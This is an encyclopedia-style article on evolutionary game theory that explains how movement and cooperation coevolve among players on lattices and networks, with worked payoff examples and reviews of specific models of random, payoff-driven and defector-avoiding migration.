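# Coevolution of movement and strategy in spatial games

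## What is a spatial social dilemma, and in what sense can movement evolve in it?

Coevolution of movement and strategy in spatial games is a topic in evolutionary game theory and theoretical biology. It concerns populations whose players interact only with those near them, choose between helping and exploiting, and can move. Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price founded in 1973, applies the mathematics of games to natural selection. Payoffs represent reproductive success, so strategies with higher payoffs leave more copies, by birth or by imitation, and the players need not reason.

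A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by not helping, although all do better if all help. Selection therefore seems bound to remove the helpers. Martin Nowak and Robert May showed in 1992 that one way helpers can survive is for players to have fixed places, so that helpers can live next to other helpers. But most animals and many microbes move, and being able to leave its neighbours changes a player's situation. If the tendency to move is heritable, selection acts on it too, and movement and strategy evolve together.

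### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. A cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to help its partner, while a defector accepts help without giving any. Each player earns the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator earns the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. A player then earns more by defecting whatever its partner does, because T > R and P > S, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators. Many authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players can't do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

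Lattice studies mostly use simplified versions with fewer free numbers:

| Version | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak form | b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donation form | b | b − c | 0 | −c |

The weak form goes back to Nowak and May and has one parameter, the temptation b, which usually lies between 1 and 2. It is "weak" because P equals S, as Perc and Szolnoki (2009) explain in *Coevolutionary games*, a review of the field. Defecting earns more than cooperating against a cooperator, but the same against a defector. In the donation form, a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b, and the strict ranking holds. So b is the temptation in the weak form but the benefit in the donation form.

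In the public goods game, each member of a group decides whether to pay a fixed sum into a pool. The pool is multiplied by some factor and shared equally among all members, whether or not they paid. In the usual set-up on a square lattice, which Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013) describe in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, a group is a player and its four neighbours. A payer therefore gets back only a fifth of its own multiplied payment, and loses by paying whenever the factor is below five.

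Without space, cooperation fails in all of these games, at least when the last has an ordinary growth factor. Suppose everyone is equally likely to meet everyone and a share x of the population cooperates. In the weak form, a cooperator then earns x per meeting on average and a defector earns bx. Because both types meet the same mix of partners, defectors earn more at every value of x, and their share grows until no cooperators remain.

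### Why clusters protect cooperators

A lattice is a grid of sites on which players meet their nearest neighbours. On a square lattice, these are usually the four players to the north, south, east and west, though some studies also include the four on the diagonals. To avoid edges, modellers join the left side of the grid to the right and the top to the bottom. Each player plays the game with all its neighbours, adds up what it earns, and then has a chance to change its strategy.

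The imitation rule determines how a player's strategy changes. Under the simplest rule, copying the best, the player compares its total payoff with those of all its neighbours and adopts the strategy of whoever earned the most. Imitation can also represent reproduction, with the best neighbour's offspring replacing the player.

On a full lattice with four neighbours per player, in the weak form with b = 1.4, a cooperator earns 1 from each cooperating neighbour and a defector earns 1.4. Cooperators can therefore outscore defectors only where they have more cooperating neighbours, as they do along a straight border between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors. A cooperator on the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the defector facing it has one and earns 1.4. If players copy the best scorer in their neighbourhood, the defector becomes a cooperator and the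 border moves one row into the defectors' block.

A lone cooperator among defectors earns nothing and vanishes at once, so cooperators need to start as a group to advance. Four in a two-by-two square are enough. Each has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2, while the defectors next to them earn 1.4. For the corners of such a block to grow when R = 1 and P = 0, T must be less than 2 + 2S, with S above −1 (Hauert 2002, *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*). In the weak form, this becomes b < 2.

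A lone defector can also spread among cooperators. It earns 5.6, more than the 4 that any cooperator can reach, so all four of its neighbours copy it. The original defector is now surrounded by defectors and earns nothing, but its four copies each touch three cooperators and earn 4.2, so the patch grows from five defectors to thirteen and then to twenty-five. By then it is a diamond, and each defector along its flanks touches only two cooperators and earns 2.8. A cooperator bordering a flank has a cooperating neighbour behind it that earns 4, so it keeps cooperating. In the next round only the corners of the diamond advance. With b below 4/3 the patch would have stopped at five, since a defector with three cooperating neighbours would then earn less than 4.

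Defectors gain where the border is ragged and cooperators gain where it is straight, and the two can coexist indefinitely while the border shifts. This survival of cooperators through clustering is called network reciprocity, or spatial reciprocity. In Nowak and May's own lattice, each player had eight neighbours and also played against itself. The textbook chapter *Part III. Spatial interactions on a grid* rebuilds their model with b = 1.85 and 90% cooperators at the start, and reports their finding that the share of cooperators settles near 0.318 from most starting points.

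Space does not favour cooperation in every game. In the snowdrift game, also called hawk–dove, S is larger than P, so it pays to cooperate with a defector, and the two strategies coexist even without space. Hauert found that putting players on a lattice generally lowers the share of cooperators in this game.

### Noise, and how much depends on it

Copying the best is deterministic, and it requires each player to survey its whole neighbourhood. Many later studies use the Fermi rule instead, which Szabó and Tőke (1998) brought to lattice games in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*. A player picks one neighbour at random and copies its strategy with probability

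W = 1 / (1 + exp[(U − V) / K]),

where U is the player's own total payoff, V is the neighbour's, and K is the amount of noise. At a tie the chance is one half. With the common choice K = 0.1, a player copies a neighbour that is 0.1 ahead with probability 0.73 and one that is 0.1 behind with probability 0.27. Larger gaps leave little to chance: the border cooperator earning 3 would copy the defector earning 1.4 about once in nine million tries. (Some authors let the player pass its strategy on to the neighbour, which swaps the roles in the formula and leaves its shape alone.) The even odds at a tie matter most when the game includes abstainers, players who decline to play for a small sure payoff, because everyone surrounded by abstainers earns the same.

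Even with very little noise, the Fermi rule does not behave like copying the best, because its random updating makes borders ragged, which helps defectors. On the straight border, a defector converts only if it happens to pick the cooperator in front of it, so it converts alone. It then has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1, while the defectors on either side of it touch two cooperators each and earn 2.8. Three of its four neighbours are defectors who earn more than it does, so it will probably switch back at its next turn.

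Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005) measured the effect in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*. On the square lattice, the highest temptation at which cooperators survive peaks at a noise level of about K = 0.32 and falls to 1 as the noise goes to zero or grows without limit. So at b = 1.4, cooperators die out under the Fermi rule when the noise is low enough, although they persist under copying the best. The structure of the lattice also matters, since on the kagome lattice cooperators survive up to b = 1.5 even as the noise goes to zero. Each player there also has four neighbours, but many of these neighbours are linked to one another in overlapping triangles.

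Small modelling conventions can change these figures substantially. Szabó and Tőke followed Nowak and May in letting players play against themselves, which gives each cooperator an extra point and defectors nothing extra. With K = 0.1, they found 51.5% cooperators at b = 1.4, and cooperators survived until b reached about 1.85. A statement that cooperation survives "at b = 1.4" therefore means little unless it also specifies the imitation rule, the neighbourhood and the treatment of self-play. The same is true of every comparison between a model with movement and one without.

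### Assortment

The donation form allows a compact statement of how much clustering is enough. A cooperator's partner is itself a cooperator with some probability, and a defector's partner is a cooperator with some other probability. Assortment, written r, is the first probability minus the second, in other words the degree to which cooperators meet cooperators more often than defectors do. A cooperator thus receives the benefit b more often than a defector does, by the margin r, and it pays the cost c in every game. It earns more than a defector on average when

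rb > c.

The inequality has the same form as Hamilton's rule for helping relatives. If cooperators meet cooperators 70% of the time and defectors meet them 40% of the time, r is the difference, 0.3, and the benefit must be more than 3.3 times the cost. In a well-mixed population r is zero, so no benefit is large enough. On the lattice, counting only the players along a straight border, three of a cooperator's four neighbours cooperate and one of a defector's four does, so r is one half. Around a lone defector r is negative, because all four of the defector's neighbours cooperate, while each of those cooperators has only three cooperating neighbours.

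The condition compares average earnings, which don't fully predict which strategy spreads. Clustered cooperators also compete with one another for the same sites, which can offset part of what they gain by clustering. Assortment is still the main quantity to track once players start to move, because movement can bring cooperators together or scatter them and give defectors new cooperators to exploit.

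### Empty sites

Players need empty sites to move into, and a lattice that has them is called diluted. Its density ρ is the share of sites that hold a player, so 7,000 players on a 100 by 100 grid give ρ = 0.7. Dilution changes the game even if nobody moves, because players then differ in how many neighbours they have and empty sites can shield a cluster from invasion.

When players are placed at random on a square lattice at low density, they form only separate clusters, and a strategy that spreads by imitation cannot leave the cluster where it began. Above a density called the percolation threshold, a single connected cluster runs across the lattice. No exact formula exists for this threshold when each site has four neighbours, so the value comes from simulation. Ziff (2011), in *Results for a critical threshold, the correction-to-scaling exponent and susceptibility amplitude ratio*, gives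 it as 0.592746.

Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *If players are sparse social dilemmas are too*, ran the prisoner's dilemma on four kinds of diluted lattice with immobile players and the Fermi rule. Cooperation peaked at an intermediate density on each lattice, and when the temptation was close to the level at which cooperators would normally die out, that density was slightly above the percolation threshold. They explain that cooperators cannot form compact clusters below the threshold, while far above it defectors have too many routes to reach them. The peak disappeared when they replaced imitation with a rule under which each player chooses its best reply to its current neighbours, which is good evidence that the effect depends on strategies spreading from player to player. For the square lattice, they quote a threshold of 0.5, which applies when links are removed at random. But they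 emptied sites, for which the correct threshold is 0.59, and this may account for part of the small gap between the threshold and the best density.

The peak also depends on the imitation rule. When Wang and colleagues had players copy the best, the population often froze into an arrangement that depended on where the players had started, and there was no longer a clear optimum at an intermediate density. The value of 0.59 is only a rough guide for another reason: it applies to players scattered at random, and players who move in response to their payoffs do not stay that way. Movement also lets separate clusters meet, so a strategy can cross a lattice that would have confined it if everyone had stayed put.

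### Three things called coevolution

When a model includes empty sites, the modeller has to specify who moves, when and where. Researchers have done this in three ways that differ in what, if anything, selection can act on.

In the simplest models, all players follow the same movement rule, which ignores payoffs. Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon (2007), in *Does mobility decrease cooperation?*, put cooperators and defectors on a four-neighbour lattice with b = 1.4 and a copy-the-best rule for updating strategies. In every round, each player chose one of its four adjacent sites at random and, if that site was empty, moved there with probability m. The experimenters set m, which was the same for all players and never changed. The players moved and their strategies evolved, but, as Vainstein and colleagues write, "mobility traits do not evolve".

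Other models also give every player the same movement rule, but make it depend on the player's success. In *Mobility restores the mechanism which supports cooperation in the voluntary prisoner's dilemma* (Cardinot, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2019), each player compares its average payoff per neighbour with the average across its neighbourhood, itself included. The worse it does by comparison, the more likely it is to move to an adjacent empty site. This creates feedback between positions and strategies that random movement lacks. When a defector moves in, its neighbours' payoffs fall, some of them copy it and others leave, and those who leave change the payoffs wherever they arrive. But the rule itself stays the same throughout the run. Two players in the same circumstances have the same chance of moving, so there is no more mobile type that could outbreed a less mobile one.

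Movement evolves in the strict sense only when players differ in how they move and pass the difference on. Vainstein and colleagues summarise a model by Koella in which players inherited both their tendency to cooperate and the distance over which they scattered their offspring. Although the model's rules did not link the two traits, selection produced altruists whose offspring stayed close and egoists whose offspring travelled far, which made the altruists' clusters more stable. Movement in this model was dispersal, which means leaving the birthplace, usually once in a lifetime and before reproducing, with no movement from site to site afterwards.

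Other parts of a model can also evolve instead of being fixed in advance, as in one case that Perc and Szolnoki review. Szabó and colleagues gave each player its own value of K, the noise in the Fermi rule. Whenever a player considered copying a neighbour's strategy, it also considered copying the neighbour's K, in a separate draw with the same odds. One of the twenty starting values took over the population, and it was close to the value that gives the most cooperation when imposed on everyone. Treating the movement probability m in this way would turn the model of Vainstein and colleagues into one in which movement evolves. Selection would not necessarily favour the level of movement that best supports cooperation, however. A model with one rule for everybody can show which level is best for cooperation, but not which level selection favours.

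In the models of *Pattern Formation in Agent-Based and PDE Models for Evolutionary Games* (2025), players who move towards higher payoffs seem to lower the population's average payoff, though some individuals earn more than they would in a well-mixed population. Movement could then be a social dilemma of its own, because each player is tempted to move even though the population does worse as a result. The paper leaves to future work whether such movement would evolve, but it points to the standard test, which is to introduce a rare mutant with a slightly different movement rate and see whether it spreads among the residents.

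The word "coevolution" does not distinguish these cases, because researchers use it differently. Cardinot and colleagues call their model coevolutionary because positions change along with strategies, whereas *Pattern Formation in Agent-Based and PDE Models for Evolutionary Games* reserves the term for movement rules that themselves evolve. Perc and Szolnoki report finding no earlier use of the term for mobility, and they apply it to all movement during the game, including random walks. Four years later, Perc and colleagues discussed mobile players in a separate section from coevolutionary rules. They sorted studies by whether movement was independent of the game or driven by it. *Opportunistic Migration in Spatial Evolutionary Games* (2013) makes almost the same division, between random and purposeful movement, and neither division accounts for inheritance.

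It is clearer to call a movement rule shared when the modeller gives every player the same one, and heritable when players carry different ones that selection can act on. Either kind can be conditional, meaning that movement depends on a player's payoff or neighbours. Cardinot and colleagues' rule is shared and conditional, while Koella's dispersal distance is heritable and, judging from the summary, unconditional.

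Moving also differs from rewiring, the subject of a larger literature in which players sit on a network and cut or form links. In a model by Santos and colleagues that Perc and Szolnoki describe, a cooperator linked to a defector can try to redirect that link to a random neighbour of the defector, and it keeps all its other partners. A player on a lattice that wants to get away from one defector must step away from its cooperating neighbours too. It can move only to a free site, and its new neighbours cannot refuse it. Rewiring therefore tends to produce assortment more directly than movement does. Perc and Szolnoki warn that a rule by which cooperators seek out cooperators will favour cooperation almost by construction, and they ask modellers to give defectors the same skill in choosing partners. The warning also applies to movement, because a defector has at least as much reason as a cooperator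 to look for better neighbours.

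## What happens when players move by a fixed rule?

A defector on a lattice gains nothing more from its neighbours once they copy it. If it can move, it may leave them and look for new cooperators. In 1993, Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar studied a version of this problem in which the cooperators stay put and play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then repeating their partner's last action. Tit-for-tat punishes a defector who stays. But according to Vainstein and colleagues' summary of the result, mobile defectors could invade such a population because they moved on to new victims before the cooperators could retaliate.

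Movement also helps cooperators by letting them escape defectors and letting small, separate clusters meet and merge. Ichinose, Saito and Suzuki (2013), in *Collective Chasing Behavior between Cooperators and Defectors in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, present the two effects as rival possibilities. Which effect is stronger often depends on details that look minor, such as whether players move before or after they copy one another. Models with a shared movement rule help identify these details because the modeller can change one at a time. They are also needed as a comparison for models in which movement evolves, because movement affects the outcome even when selection doesn't act on it.

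### Random movement

The simplest case is the random walk of Vainstein and colleagues, with b = 1.4 and players who copy the best. They scattered equal numbers of cooperators and defectors over a 100 by 100 lattice and varied the density ρ and the movement probability m. They ran the model both with players copying before they move and with players moving before they copy.

Without movement, cooperators made up about 20% of the players at density 0.7 and 52% at density 0.9. When players copied before moving, a small amount of movement raised the cooperators' share over a broad range of densities, and with m = 0.1 the share was highest at a density of about 0.75. More movement lowered it. At density 0.7 the cooperators died out once m passed about 0.33, and with m = 1 there were fewer of them than in the immobile population at every density. On a sparse lattice any movement wiped out the cooperators,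 because small clusters of them survive there only as long as no defector can reach them.

The gain from a little movement appears abruptly, with quite different outcomes at m = 0 and at a very small m. The reason seems to be that empty sites act as fixed barriers when nobody moves. In earlier work with immobile players, Vainstein and Arenzon found that cooperators do best on a lattice with only a few empty sites, which block advancing defectors. Wang and colleagues found no clear optimum when players copied the best, so the best density for immobile players is uncertain under this rule. The barriers presumably hold back cooperators too, and even rare movement shifts them.

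Players move less often than the value of m, because a step succeeds only if the chosen site is empty. When players are scattered at random, the probability of this is about 1 − ρ. At density 0.7, the critical m of 0.33 therefore amounts to roughly one step every ten rounds. At density 0.9, a player with m = 1 moves no more often than that, which may be why cooperators survived there at every value of m. This conversion is rough because, as Vainstein and colleagues warn, actual movement is not a simple function of m and ρ, since clusters form and the dynamics can become very slow.

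When moving comes before copying, cooperators do much better. At intermediate densities they could take over the whole population, and both strategies coexisted only above a density of about 0.7. At density 0.24, raising m changed the outcome from all defectors to all cooperators. Two cooperators placed among defectors sometimes started a takeover, and their chances improved with m as long as there was room to move.

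The difference arises because players carry their payoffs with them. Suppose a cooperator earns 3 from three cooperating neighbours, then steps out of its cluster and lands next to a defector who has earned 1.4. If copying comes next, the defector becomes a cooperator. If the two had to play each other before copying, the cooperator would earn nothing from that game and the defector 1.4, so the cooperator would become a defector. Cooperators who start next to defectors also benefit, because their low payoffs would get them converted if they stayed, but they may survive if they move away. An animal that feeds in one place and then breeds in another is closer to this second order, in which players move before copying, and one that breeds before it moves is closer to the first.

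Sicardi, Fort and colleagues (2009), in *Random mobility and spatial structure often enhance cooperation*, tested whether these results hold outside the weak form of the prisoner's dilemma. They kept T = 1.4, R = 1 and P = 0 and varied S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. When players copied before moving, the results were exactly the same for every S between −0.2 and 2/15, which includes some strict prisoner's dilemmas and some mild snowdrift games. This is because copying the best depends only on which of two payoffs is larger, so changing S has no effect until it reverses some comparison. For example, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour earns 3 + S, and a defector touching two cooperators earns 2.8, so the cooperator is ahead as long as S is above −0.2. Below that value, cooperators died out at all densities once players moved.

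When movement came first, the penalty for being exploited mattered far less. At density 0.5, cooperators could still take over completely or almost completely with S as low as −2.5.

In the snowdrift game, the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population settles at S / (S + T − 1), which is 60% for S = 0.6 and T = 1.4. A full lattice usually gives a lower share. Sicardi and colleagues found that lattices with empty sites and moving players tend to give a higher share than a well-mixed population, except at high densities. They also studied the stag hunt, where R > T > P > S. In this game, each player does best if both cooperate, but cooperating alone is the worst outcome. When T was 0.9 and players copied strategies before moving, constant movement greatly raised cooperation at densities of 0.7 and above, often to 100%, but destroyed it on sparse lattices.

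So random movement is neither good nor bad for cooperation in general. All these results come from copy-the-best rules. Sicardi and colleagues leave open whether some simple condition, like Hamilton's rule, could predict when cooperators survive among mobile players.

### Moving towards higher payoffs

Helbing and Yu (2009), in *The outbreak of cooperation among success-driven individuals under noisy conditions*, introduced a rule they call success-driven migration. On its turn, a player considers the empty sites in a square centred on its own position and 2M + 1 sites wide (121 sites in total when M = 5). It calculates what it would earn at each empty site with its present strategy, then moves to the best one, or to the nearest of the best if several tie. If no site is better than its own, it stays. After moving or staying, it copies its most successful neighbour.

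Cooperators and defectors move by the same rule, and both look for cooperating neighbours. When a cooperator joins another cooperator, the place becomes more attractive for both. But a defector gains nothing by joining another defector when P = 0, so defectors follow cooperators and tend to end up at the edges of clusters of cooperators.

Helbing and Yu deliberately made conditions hard for cooperators. They moved some players to random places and reset the strategies of 5% of players, choosing defection in 95% of these cases, so a reset produced a cooperator only about once in 400 updates. Copying and migration together could sustain cooperation under this noise, but neither could alone. With both, cooperation also emerged in populations that defectors had dominated. When players could only copy, cooperators at the edge of a cluster imitated more successful defectors. Migration also let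 them leave, although escape takes time and constant challenges can still destroy a cluster.

*Game Theoretical Interactions of Moving Agents* (2009) reports simulations with random flips of strategy in which cooperation stayed high with M = 5. Moderate noise of this kind sometimes raised cooperation above its level without noise. The paper draws an analogy with physics in which the negative of the total payoff corresponds to energy. Noise may then act like heat, shaking the population out of poor arrangements where it would otherwise get stuck.

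An obvious objection is that the players know too much, because they can test a site without penalty and learn exactly what they would earn there. *Moving Away from Nasty Encounters Enhances Cooperation in Ecological Prisoner's Dilemma Game* describes this foresight as key to the result and a rather strong requirement. Buesser, Tomassini and Antonioni, in *Opportunistic Migration in Spatial Evolutionary Games*, tested part of the objection by limiting how many sites a player could try. They placed 1,000 players at density 0.5, with eight neighbouring sites each, and let a player either move or copy its most successful neighbour at each turn. Averaged over a wide range of prisoner's dilemmas, cooperators made up 33% of the population when players tried 20 random sites within a short radius, and 41% when they tried just one. Extensive search is therefore unnecessary and may slightly reduce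 cooperation. But players still knew a site's payoff before moving there, so the experiment does not show what happens without that knowledge.

The imitation rule matters much more than the search. When Buesser and colleagues replaced copying the best with the Fermi rule, cooperators vanished from the prisoner's dilemma at noise levels K of 1 or less, despite the migration. At K = 100, cooperators took over almost everywhere, including in a harsh game with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. On a full lattice of immobile players, so much noise has the opposite effect, leaving cooperators no protection.

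At K = 100, payoffs hardly affect copying. In that harsh game, a defector surrounded by eight cooperators earns 12 and a cooperator surrounded by eight others earns 8, yet the cooperator would copy the defector with a probability of only 0.51. Payoffs still determine where players move, however, so cooperators gather in clusters with defectors around them. Buesser and colleagues suggest that cooperation then spreads because players have different numbers of neighbours. Suppose a defector at the edge of a cluster has three neighbours, all cooperators, who have six neighbours each. The defector always considers copying a cooperator, while each of those cooperators considers copying the defector only one time in six. Near-random copying will therefore convert the defector about twice as often as the defector converts any of its neighbours. Cooperation spreads here because of a rather special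 combination, in which payoffs guide movement but have little effect on copying.

The neighbourhood must also be small. In one example, a block of nine cooperators is surrounded by defectors, with T = 1.4 and S = 0. If players interact with their eight nearest neighbours, the central cooperator earns 8 and the best-placed defector earns 4.2. If they interact with all 28 players within three sites, the cooperator still earns 8, but the defector interacts with seven cooperators and earns 9.8. Buesser and colleagues found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma declined as the interaction radius grew, and that migration could not prevent this.

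### How far players move, and what it costs them

How far players could move made little difference in these simulations. With 20 test sites, the average share of cooperators fell only from 33% to 30% as the migration radius rose from 1.5 to 5 sites. In *Options for mobility and network reciprocity to jointly yield robust cooperation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) are more wary of long moves. In their model, players either move adaptively within a given radius or stay and learn from neighbours. Raising the radius or the probability of moving can weaken network reciprocity, because players are less likely to meet their old partners. Li and colleagues found that local moves could be particularly favourable, and that movement worked best together with network reciprocity when few players moved at a time. When moving has a cost, they link the failure of local movement to a shortage of empty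 sites.

Density also has a different effect when movement is directed. Cooperation does badly among random walkers on a sparse lattice if they copy before they move, but Buesser and colleagues found that when directed players copied the best performer, there was more cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at density 0.2 than at 0.5 or 0.8. Cooperators who can find each other do not need a crowded lattice, and they gain from having fewer defectors around them. This does not hold for every directed rule. In *Evolution of Cooperation Driven by Reputation-Based Migration*, Cong, Wu and colleagues (2012) had players leave neighbourhoods with a poor record of cooperating, and reported that this promoted cooperation at relatively high densities and moderate temptations.

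Bara, Santos and Turrini (2024), in *The impact of mobility costs on cooperation and welfare in spatial social dilemmas*, found that a cost of movement has a less regular effect than simply dampening what free movement does. In their pollution game, a cooperator pays to clean its own site and the adjacent ones, while a defector earns a benefit and pollutes the sites around it, with an effect that fades with the square of the distance. Players can move to any empty site and choose the one where pollution plus travel cost, at μ per unit of distance, is lowest. They also copy the adjacent player with the lowest total expense, including what that player has just spent on moving.

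The effect of μ depends on how fast players move compared with how fast they change strategy. If movement is so fast that strategies are effectively fixed, lower movement costs lead to more clustering and a larger fall in the pollution players experience. When players copy strategies and move at the same pace, the effect is not monotonic. With only 20 players on a lattice of 50 by 50 sites, cooperation was lowest when the cost of moving was above zero but below about 0.4. At zero cost, the share of cooperators stayed close to its starting value, and at high costs, cooperators could spread even from a minority.

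Bara and colleagues explain this by which players move. A lone cooperator has no reason to leave the site it has cleaned, whereas a lone defector has polluted its own site. When the travel cost is low but not zero, defectors therefore move while cooperators stay, and the defectors reach the cooperators before they have formed clusters. At zero cost, cooperators also move and find each other. At high cost, nearly everyone stays, and the few cooperators whom defectors disturb have time to form clusters.

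A short calculation supports the explanation. A lone defector suffers one unit of its own pollution if it stays. Moving a distance r away reduces this to 1/r² but costs μr. The total is lowest at r = (2/μ)^(1/3), where it equals 3(μ/2)^(2/3). This is less than one only when μ is below about 0.38, so above that value the defector should stay where it is, unless its cloud of pollution is very small. Bara and colleagues give a limit of 2, but that is the value of μ at which the best distance shrinks to a single site, and staying is already the better choice well below it. The lower limit fits their simulations better, since the harmful range ends at about 0.4.

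The harmful range was much less pronounced with 50 or 80 players, and cooperators could grow from less than 30% of the players to a majority. Even 80 players fill only 3% of this lattice, so these densities are not comparable with those of the random-walk models. Bara and colleagues also gave a fifth of the players a different travel cost from the rest. The group with the lower travel cost ended up with more than its proportional share of the cooperators. The costs did not evolve, but the result suggests that a link between mobility and cooperation can arise even when the rules don't impose one.

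### When each player's gain lowers the average

The effect of movement can be measured by the average payoff as well as by the rise in cooperation. In *Pattern Formation in Agent-Based and PDE Models for Evolutionary Games*, Yao, Xu and Cooney compared random and payoff-driven movement in a snowdrift game played in a row of 100 patches. A cooperator earns 2 from another cooperator and nothing from a defector. A defector earns 4 from a cooperator and −1 from another defector. Payoffs determine births and deaths, and crowding limits the numbers in each patch. Without any spatial pattern, two thirds of the population are defectors, and cooperators and defectors both earn 2/3 on average.

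When players moved at random and defectors moved more than about 50 times as fast as cooperators, an evenly spread population broke up into regions of high and low density, and both strategies gained in numbers and average payoff. Biologists call this mechanism a Turing instability, after Alan Turing, who showed that differences in the speed of diffusion can turn a uniform mixture into a pattern.

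The result was worse with payoff-driven movement. Yao and colleagues gave both strategies the same rate of movement and varied how strongly cooperators favoured neighbouring patches with higher payoffs, while defectors hardly responded to payoffs. Nothing changed until the cooperators' sensitivity reached about 6, where a cooperator is 1.8 times as likely to choose a patch if its payoff is 0.1 higher. Above that, patterns formed, and the average payoff and population size both dropped sharply. Both recovered a little at higher sensitivities but stayed below their levels in the well-mixed population.

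To see how this can happen, suppose two patches each hold 200 defectors and 100 cooperators, and all the second patch's cooperators move to the first. Every cooperator now meets other cooperators half the time instead of a third, so its payoff rises from 0.67 to 1. The first patch's defectors also gain, earning 1.5. But the 200 defectors left behind meet only each other and earn −1. The average over all 600 players falls from 0.67 to 0.5, even though every player who moved gained.

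It is uncertain how general this result is, because it depends on the type of model. Yao and colleagues also studied a continuum version, which replaces individuals with smooth densities that change according to partial differential equations. Helbing (2009), in *Pattern formation, social forces, and diffusion instability in games with success-driven motion*, had used an earlier continuum model to show that movement towards success can make cooperators gather locally, and that this can support cooperation where the usual non-spatial equations predict its extinction. In such models, if both strategies diffuse equally fast and the cooperators respond strongly enough to payoffs, ripples of every sufficiently short wavelength grow. The model then predicts ever finer patterns, which makes no biological sense. Yao and colleagues could avoid this by letting players sense payoffs over a small interval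 instead of at a point, or by making defectors diffuse faster.

When defectors diffused 42 times as fast as cooperators, the continuum model produced sensible patterns, in which a stronger response to payoffs raised the average payoff of both strategies. In the individual-based model, under similar conditions, a stronger response lowered both averages. Cooperators gained relative to defectors in both models. The finding that profitable moves can lower a population's average payoff therefore rests on the individual-based simulations, for one game and one set of payoffs.

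### Leaving defectors behind

A modeller can also give cooperators a rule of their own, such as leaving when they meet too many defectors. Perc and Szolnoki's warning about rules that favour one strategy applies here, but *Sharp thresholds limit the benefit of defector avoidance in cooperation on networks* (Fahimipour, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) shows that cooperators often do not benefit from such a rule. In its model, each point of a network is a habitat patch where many individuals play a snowdrift game, and the links are routes between patches. Defectors leave at a constant rate. Cooperators leave after defectors have cheated them several times in a row. If the limit is three times, cooperators leave at a rate proportional to d³, where d is the share of defectors in the patch.

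Under this rule, when links are weak, every patch settles at the same mixture that it would have reached alone. When links are strong enough, this uniform state becomes unstable, and cooperators form the majority in some patches and largely leave others. This happens when an eigenvalue of the matrix that describes the network's links exceeds a threshold, which is 15.13 for the payoffs in the main example. For two patches, the eigenvalue is twice the strength of the link, so the link must be stronger than 7.56. In a larger network, one patch with 15 links of strength one is enough. Cooperators did best in patches that were well connected, but not in the best connected ones.

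The rule did not work if cooperators left after being cheated once, because their rate of leaving then did not rise steeply enough with the share of defectors to break up the uniform state. The more consecutive defections cooperators tolerated, the lower the threshold tended to be. By contrast, Athena Aktipis found that cooperators who walk away after a single defection can invade a population of defectors, though her walkers compete as individuals and do not form large, well-mixed patches.

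Kroumi (2025), in *Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar rule. His population consists of many separate groups that play public goods games. The offspring of cooperators have an extra chance of migrating, αd^γ, where d is again the share of defectors, α sets the strength of the response and a high γ means high tolerance. When background migration is rare and selection weak, this extra migration changes the chance that a single cooperator's descendants take over the population by an amount proportional to

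α(2 − γ) / [6γ(γ + 1)].

Cooperators benefit from their rule if they are sensitive to defectors (γ below 2). More tolerant cooperators (γ above 2) do worse than if they had ignored defectors, although the harm becomes negligible as γ grows very large. When background migration is frequent, the rule has no effect at any γ.

The two results answer different questions, which probably accounts for most of the conflict. Fahimipour and colleagues ask when large, evenly mixed patches will break up into havens for cooperators and areas that cooperators have left. Kroumi asks whether one cooperator's lineage can spread through groups that rare migration has already made nearly uniform. In the first case, a steep response to defectors breaks the uniformity, and strong links make this easier. In the second, cooperators need to leave early, before defectors have taken over the group. Defectors can't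 choose when to leave in either model, so if anything both models favor the cooperators.

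## Can movement restore a broken cycle of cooperation, defection and abstention?

Players can avoid defectors by moving away or by declining to play. When players can abstain, each strategy has a rival that replaces it, so cooperators can recover after defectors have overrun them. This recovery fails under some rules for how players copy one another, but Cardinot and colleagues found that it returns when players can move. This is surprising because, in the best-known work on rock-paper-scissors, fast movement wipes out two of the three competing types.

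### The voluntary prisoner's dilemma

The voluntary prisoner's dilemma adds abstainers to the weak form of the game. An abstainer receives a small, guaranteed payoff σ, between 0 and 1, and so does its opponent, because the two don't play the game.

| Player | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against an abstainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | 0 | σ |
| Defector | b | 0 | σ |
| Abstainer | σ | σ | σ |

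Abstaining is worse than mutual cooperation but better than mutual defection. The idea comes from public goods games in which players could refuse to join, as Szabó and Fáth (2007) explain in *Evolutionary games on graphs*.

With σ = 0.5 and b = 1.4 on a full lattice with four neighbours per player, an abstainer always earns 2. A lone defector among cooperators earns 5.6 while the cooperators next to it earn 3, so defectors invade cooperators. A defector inside a block of defectors earns nothing, and one on the block's edge facing an abstainer earns 0.5, so abstainers invade defectors. A cooperator on the edge of a block of cooperators, facing an abstainer, earns 3.5, so cooperators invade abstainers. Biologists call such a closed chain cyclic dominance. In the standard example, rock-paper-scissors, each type beats the next directly. Here, however, a cooperator and an abstainer earn the same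 when they meet, so cooperators replace abstainers only because they also have cooperating neighbours.

*Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation* (Szabó and Hauert, 2002) compared well-mixed populations with players on square lattices, mostly of 400 by 400 sites. Players followed the Fermi rule, copying neighbours with higher payoffs with some noise (K = 0.1), and the payoff for abstaining was σ = 0.3. In the well-mixed population, everyone eventually abstained, whatever the temptation to defect and the starting mix of strategies.

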